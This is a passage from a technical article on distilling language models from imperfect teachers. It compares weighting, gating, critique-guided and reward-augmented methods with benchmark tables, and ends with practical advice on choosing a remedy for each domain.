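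They smooth these values over 33 tokens and compute each attempt's mean and variation. Attempts with a relatively high and steady signal get a weight of 0.35, those with a low or erratic signal get 0.15, and the others get 0.25. Attempts at problems the teacher solved keep a weight of 1. The original student then trains on the whole store, with the loss on each attempt multiplied by its weight.

The table shows the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter student on three competition tests, in percent.

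| Weight on problems the teacher failed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 66.4 | 58.0 | 40.5 | 55.0 |
| 0 (discarded) | 67.1 | 59.6 | 39.7 | 55.5 |
| 0.15 for all | 67.5 | 60.0 | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| 0.25 for all | 68.7 | 59.3 | 41.1 | 56.4 |
| 0.15 to 0.35, by learnability | 69.1 | 60.0 | 42.1 | 57.1 |

Most of the gain came from lowering the weight. Sorting the attempts by learnability scored half a point higher than the best constant weight, and with narrower boundaries between the groups the average was 56.4, no better than with a constant weight. Each test has only 30 problems, so the rise from 66.4% to 69.1% on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one problem.

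The signal doesn't measure correctness either; the method uses it only to rank attempts against one another. In this experiment its mean was negative in all three groups, from −0.137 in the lowest to −0.073 in the highest, so training on the solved problems made even the "high" attempts slightly less probable on average. Weighting individual tokens gave an average of 55.4, compared with 56.2 for weighting whole attempts. The researchers think this is because a low value may mark the place where the student went wrong and most needs the teacher's correction.

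The extra round of training roughly doubles the compute, from 10.64 to 21.96 GPU hours. In the same comparison, the methods with a live teacher took 36 to 48 GPU hours.

The programming problems used for training had no tests, so the researchers counted the teacher as successful if it finished normally and wrote exactly one block of valid Python. A program that runs but gives wrong answers passes this check and keeps its full weight. The student's score on one version of LiveCodeBench still rose from 42.7% to 44.5%, or about three of 167 problems. The gain may come from giving less weight to problems on which the teacher rambled or broke the format, so it is weak evidence that the method can find a teacher's programming errors.

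The mathematics labels weren't very reliable either. An earlier version of the answer checker, used for a smaller student, marked the teacher correct on 42.6% of the problems, while a later version marked it correct on 72.2%. The smaller student still improved, from 19.8% to 21.4% on AIME 2024.

### Following whichever model was right

Gating means deciding case by case whether to follow the teacher. *DuoOPD* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks both the student's attempt and an answer the teacher wrote earlier to the same question. The two results together determine how the student trains on its attempt.

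| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | Reinforce every token, most of all those the teacher prefers | Discourage every token, using scores the teacher gives with its own correct answer in view |
| Teacher wrong | Reinforce every token equally | Discourage every token, most of all those the teacher dislikes |

The teacher can therefore change the strength of the feedback but never its direction. If $d$ is the usual score, a token in an attempt that both models got right receives the weight $\log(1+e^{d})$, which is always positive. The usual scores averaged −1.31 on attempts that both Qwen models got right. A token with that score now receives a weight of +0.24, whereas plain on-policy distillation would discourage it.

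Yu and colleagues tested the rule on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A small Qwen student scored 66.97% with the rule and 64.39% with plain on-policy distillation. A three-billion-parameter Llama student scored 73.26% with the rule, up from 67.28% with plain distillation and slightly above its eight-billion-parameter teacher's 72.73%. Setting the direction by the student's correctness alone gave the Qwen student only 64.56%, so nearly all its gain came from the rule's special treatment of questions that only one of the two models answered correctly.

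Like the verifier, the rule rewards answers that are right by luck. The Qwen student started at 36.5% on questions with four options. If it either knew the answer or guessed at random, it knew about 15% of the answers, and more than half of its right answers were guesses. The rule reinforces every token of those lucky attempts, including the bad reasoning. The method is also only partly offline, because the teacher's answers are stored but the student keeps writing new attempts, which a live teacher scores.

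A developer with clean labels can decide when to use the teacher without any student attempts, by training on the label where the teacher seems unreliable and on the teacher's probabilities elsewhere. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions*, did this for a model that identifies schoolchildren's misconceptions from their written explanations. After a round of ordinary distillation, they picked out the 10.3% of examples where the 72-billion-parameter teacher's top two choices were nearly tied or where it didn't rank the labelled answer first. They divided these examples into four groups by difficulty. The student trained on the label alone for the group where the top two choices were closest, and on both the label and the teacher's probabilities for two other groups.

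For the fourth group, Liu and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's outputs alone, although the teacher had ranked the labelled answer fourth or lower on all of these examples. They chose this because many labels in their data are unreliable. But if the label is right, the example is one of the teacher's worst errors, and the student learns it with no label to correct it. The scheme suits noisy labels and a good teacher, and would be risky with clean labels and a poor teacher.

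The four-billion-parameter student classified 92.0% of explanations correctly, compared with 90.1% for the teacher and 91.2% for a student trained without the varying weights. On a separate algebra test, the student scored 84.38% and the teacher 81.25%. Both scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test had perhaps 32 or 64 questions and that the student answered one or two more correctly than the teacher.

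In *Can Students Beyond the Teacher?*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) correct the teacher's wrong predictions before the student learns from them, and start the student on easy cases that the teacher got right. They call it the first strategy that lets a student surpass its teacher, although Burns and colleagues had reported such students in 2023. Removing or correcting wrong predictions is only as reliable as the knowledge of which ones are wrong.

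### Repairing the teacher

If a developer knows what kind of mistake the teacher makes and can produce examples of the right behaviour, it may be better to fix the teacher before distillation. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, did this for models that transcribe pictures of pages. Such models tend to "correct" misprints, for example by transcribing "rodust" as "robust". This error is systematic, and a teacher that also makes it rewards it in the student.

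One experiment compared two teachers, a two-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version of it trained on 200,000 examples of reproducing text exactly, misprints included. Both received the correct transcript as text and scored the same 1,000 student transcripts. The trained teacher gave 69.58% of the student's wrong tokens a clearly lower probability than the student had (by more than 0.1), compared with 20.54% for the original model. It also clearly favoured fewer wrong tokens, 1.48% against 5.88%.

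On 500 academic pages with altered words, a student trained by reward alone reproduced 51.5% of the altered words exactly. Adding the original model as a teacher raised this to 54.4%, and using the trained teacher instead raised it to 59.9%.

Even the repaired teacher became less useful as training went on. Wang and colleagues checked which token the teacher would have chosen in the parts of altered words that a student trained by reward had transcribed correctly. The teacher's choice was wrong 9.5% of the time after 100 training steps and 42.9% after 300. They therefore reduce the teacher's influence as the student's reward on a page rises, and switch it off once any of the student's attempts at the page is nearly perfect. The student reproduced 59.9% of the altered words with this method and 55.5% with constant teacher influence. A second student did worse with constant influence (41.7%)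 than with no teacher (52.6%).

This repair was practical because a program can create both the problem and its solution by inserting misprints into any text. A developer whose teacher is wrong about drug targets can't generate examples this way and would need an expert to write or check them.

Showing the teacher a worked solution takes less compute than retraining it, but a teacher that answers correctly this way may still teach badly. Qiu and Agarwal used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher and gave it the solution to each problem. On mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, seeing the solution raised its accuracy from at most 3% to between 41% and 64%. But in a third of the cases where the solution helped, the teacher's answer closely reproduced it.

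The students gained little from their teachers' access to the solution. In the setting with the largest improvements, the teacher used its "thinking" mode and the student did not. After 100 updates, the students of teachers without the solution were 15.2 points more accurate at four billion parameters and 8.6 points at eight billion. Qiu and Agarwal conclude that students in this setting learned mostly from the teacher's longer way of reasoning. Supplying the reference text may have worked so much better in transcription because that text contains everything the task requires.

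### Critiques instead of continuations

A teacher that continues a student's faulty solution often keeps the mistake and reaches the same wrong answer, even though it mostly identifies real errors when asked to find them. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* uses this difference as the basis for a training method called CriticOPD.

When a student's attempt fails, the teacher uses the attempt and the reference answer to write a critique that lists each error with a short fix. The student's text stays unchanged through the end of the paragraph containing the last listed error. The student then writes a new ending with the critique in context, and the teacher scores that ending with the same critique in context. The student does not see the critique during the training update, so it has to learn to make the correction unprompted.

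The critique makes the teacher's guidance much more reliable. When the teacher continued from three quarters of the way through the original endings, it reached the right answer 14% of the time. From the same point in the rewritten endings, with the critique in view, it did so 67% of the time. Averaged over six mathematics tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 54.7% with CriticOPD and 50.1% with plain on-policy distillation. A 0.6-billion-parameter student scored 38.9% and 34.8%, respectively.

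Whether the content of the critique matters is less clear. When the researchers replaced it with generic feedback, the larger student still averaged 53.1%, keeping about two thirds of the gain. Much of the benefit may come from telling the student that something is wrong and letting it try again from there. Giving the student only the reference answer lowered its average to 48.7%, below plain distillation. Lee and colleagues similarly found that reasoning written to reach a known answer was harmful.

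*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) describes a cleaner test of the same point. Three training sets contained the same problems, student answers and corrected answers. The first had critiques that named the actual error, the second had critiques taken from unrelated problems, and the third had a fixed sentence asking for a correction. The models trained on them scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7% on GSM8K, in that order. The base model already scored 85.3%, so this test could hardly have shown a difference.

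In October 2026, Qiu and Agarwal reported that training on verified corrections did not reliably improve students. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, mark an error in each of several failed attempts and write an instruction for repairing it. The teacher was given the instruction and the worked solution, and continued each attempt from the error. Qiu and Agarwal kept only continuations that were correct and made sense on their own. They then replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the student's normal training updates with updates that trained it to imitate these corrections.

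The more the students trained on the corrections, the better they predicted them. But when they had to continue from a new faulty attempt, all were less accurate than students trained normally. Compared with no training, replacing every update lowered average accuracy on five competitions by 7.3 points for a four-billion-parameter student and 2.4 points for an eight-billion-parameter one.

This small pilot had 125 questions for one student and 102 for the other, with 25 and 20 held out for testing. The untrained models already solved 86–92% of the held-out questions, which left little room for improvement. The result also doesn't directly contradict CriticOPD, where the student writes the corrected ending instead of imitating the teacher's. This difference may matter because imitation brings back drift.

 

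Authorship can't be the whole explanation, however, because CriticOPD lost only 0.7 points when the teacher wrote the ending.

The two papers also measure how well teachers recognise errors in different ways, which may be why their results seem to disagree. Qiu and Agarwal asked their teacher whether a partial solution was correct so far. Even when it could see the worked solution, the teacher flagged only 13.0–25.5% of the faulty partial solutions. The 73–81% measured for CriticOPD is the share of named errors that were real. A teacher that misses most errors but is usually right about the few it names could produce both figures. CriticOPD's critic also has an easier task, because its instructions state that the final answer is wrong.

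### Adding a true reward

All these methods still rely partly on the teacher's judgement. A reward from the environment or from a test instead lets the student discover behaviour that the teacher would never show it.

In an early test with deliberately damaged teachers, Spigler (2024, *Proximal Policy Distillation*) added random noise to the parameters of networks trained to play video games, then used them to teach larger networks. Some students only imitated the teacher, in situations from either the teacher's games or their own. Others also learned from the game's score. The table gives results as a share of the undamaged teacher's score.

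| Games | Damaged teacher | Imitation, teacher's games | Imitation, own games | Imitation and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Atari games | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Four Procgen games | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Students that imitated the damaged teacher stayed close to it, while students with a reward recovered part of what the damage had removed. The Atari figures are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.80 for the students with a reward and 0.30 to 0.64 for those that imitated in their own games.

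For language models, the reward usually comes from comparing several attempts at the same problem and reinforcing those that did better than average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the student learns nothing from that problem. Early in the experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, this happened with 14–36% of problems. Their method, DiffGate, uses the teacher to fill the gap. It multiplies the teacher's scores on a failed attempt by

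$$(1-p)^{\gamma}$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts at the problem that succeeded and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the teacher's influence fades. Successful attempts receive no teacher scores at all. The table shows average accuracy for a 1.7-billion-parameter student with an eight-billion-parameter teacher. The science results come from the students trained on mathematics.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
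|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 38.2 | 27.5 |
| Imitation of teacher solutions | 15.0 | 37.6 | – |
| Teacher scores only | 19.3 | 43.2 | 36.7 |
| Reward only | 21.4 | 43.4 | 14.3 |
| DiffGate | 21.1 | 45.2 | 39.2 |
| Teacher | 26.2 | 59.6 | 47.6 |

In mathematics, adding the teacher to the reward didn't improve average accuracy, but it raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 35.2% to 39.1%. The teacher helped more in programming, where problems without a single success stayed common for longer. The science column shows a danger of relying on reward alone, since the student trained that way lost almost half its accuracy outside its training subject. A true reward allows a student to surpass its teacher in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that a small student will, and none of these students reached its teacher's average.

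Developers of leading models often add the reward after distillation instead, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. Reinforcement learning can then correct errors left by distillation, but only if the student still sometimes gives the right answer. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 16 attempts, that is 0.3% when $p$ is 0.3 and 85% when $p$ is 0.01. A systematic error that the student has copied thoroughly is therefore slow to remove, which is a reason to filter the teacher's stored outputs even when reinforcement learning will follow.

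### Choosing a remedy for a domain

In a domain with a verifier, the developer should first read samples of what the verifier accepts and rejects. The developer should then have the teacher attempt each problem several times, keep only the successes, and cap the number kept per problem so that easy problems don't crowd out the rest. If the store contains teacher scores on student attempts, a low constant weight on the problems the teacher failed is a simple first choice, and learnability weighting is worth adding only if a test shows a further gain. For problems the teacher never solves, the developer should use critiques if reference answers exist, or reinforcement learning if the student sometimes succeeds.

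The best first use of a few clean labels is to compare the teacher with the untrained student on the same questions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the teacher alone is right on 20 and the student alone is right on 10. The teacher leads by 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 11, so it isn't yet clear that the student has anything to learn from the teacher. If more labels confirm the lead, the developer can use some of them to select the teacher's more reliable answers, for example with a trust function, and mix others into the training data. The developer has to reserve a separate set of labels for testing the finished student.

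When a domain has neither a verifier nor labels, repeated sampling and a second teacher can expose some bad answers, but nothing can confirm that the rest are correct. The sensible default is then to leave the domain out of the training data, especially for facts that the student can't derive. The student gains nothing in that domain, but it also doesn't learn the teacher's mistakes from those answers. Training on other domains can still change the student's behaviour in the omitted domain, so the developer should compare its answers there before and after training. This comparison needs no labels, and a large change is a reason to have an expert review a sample.
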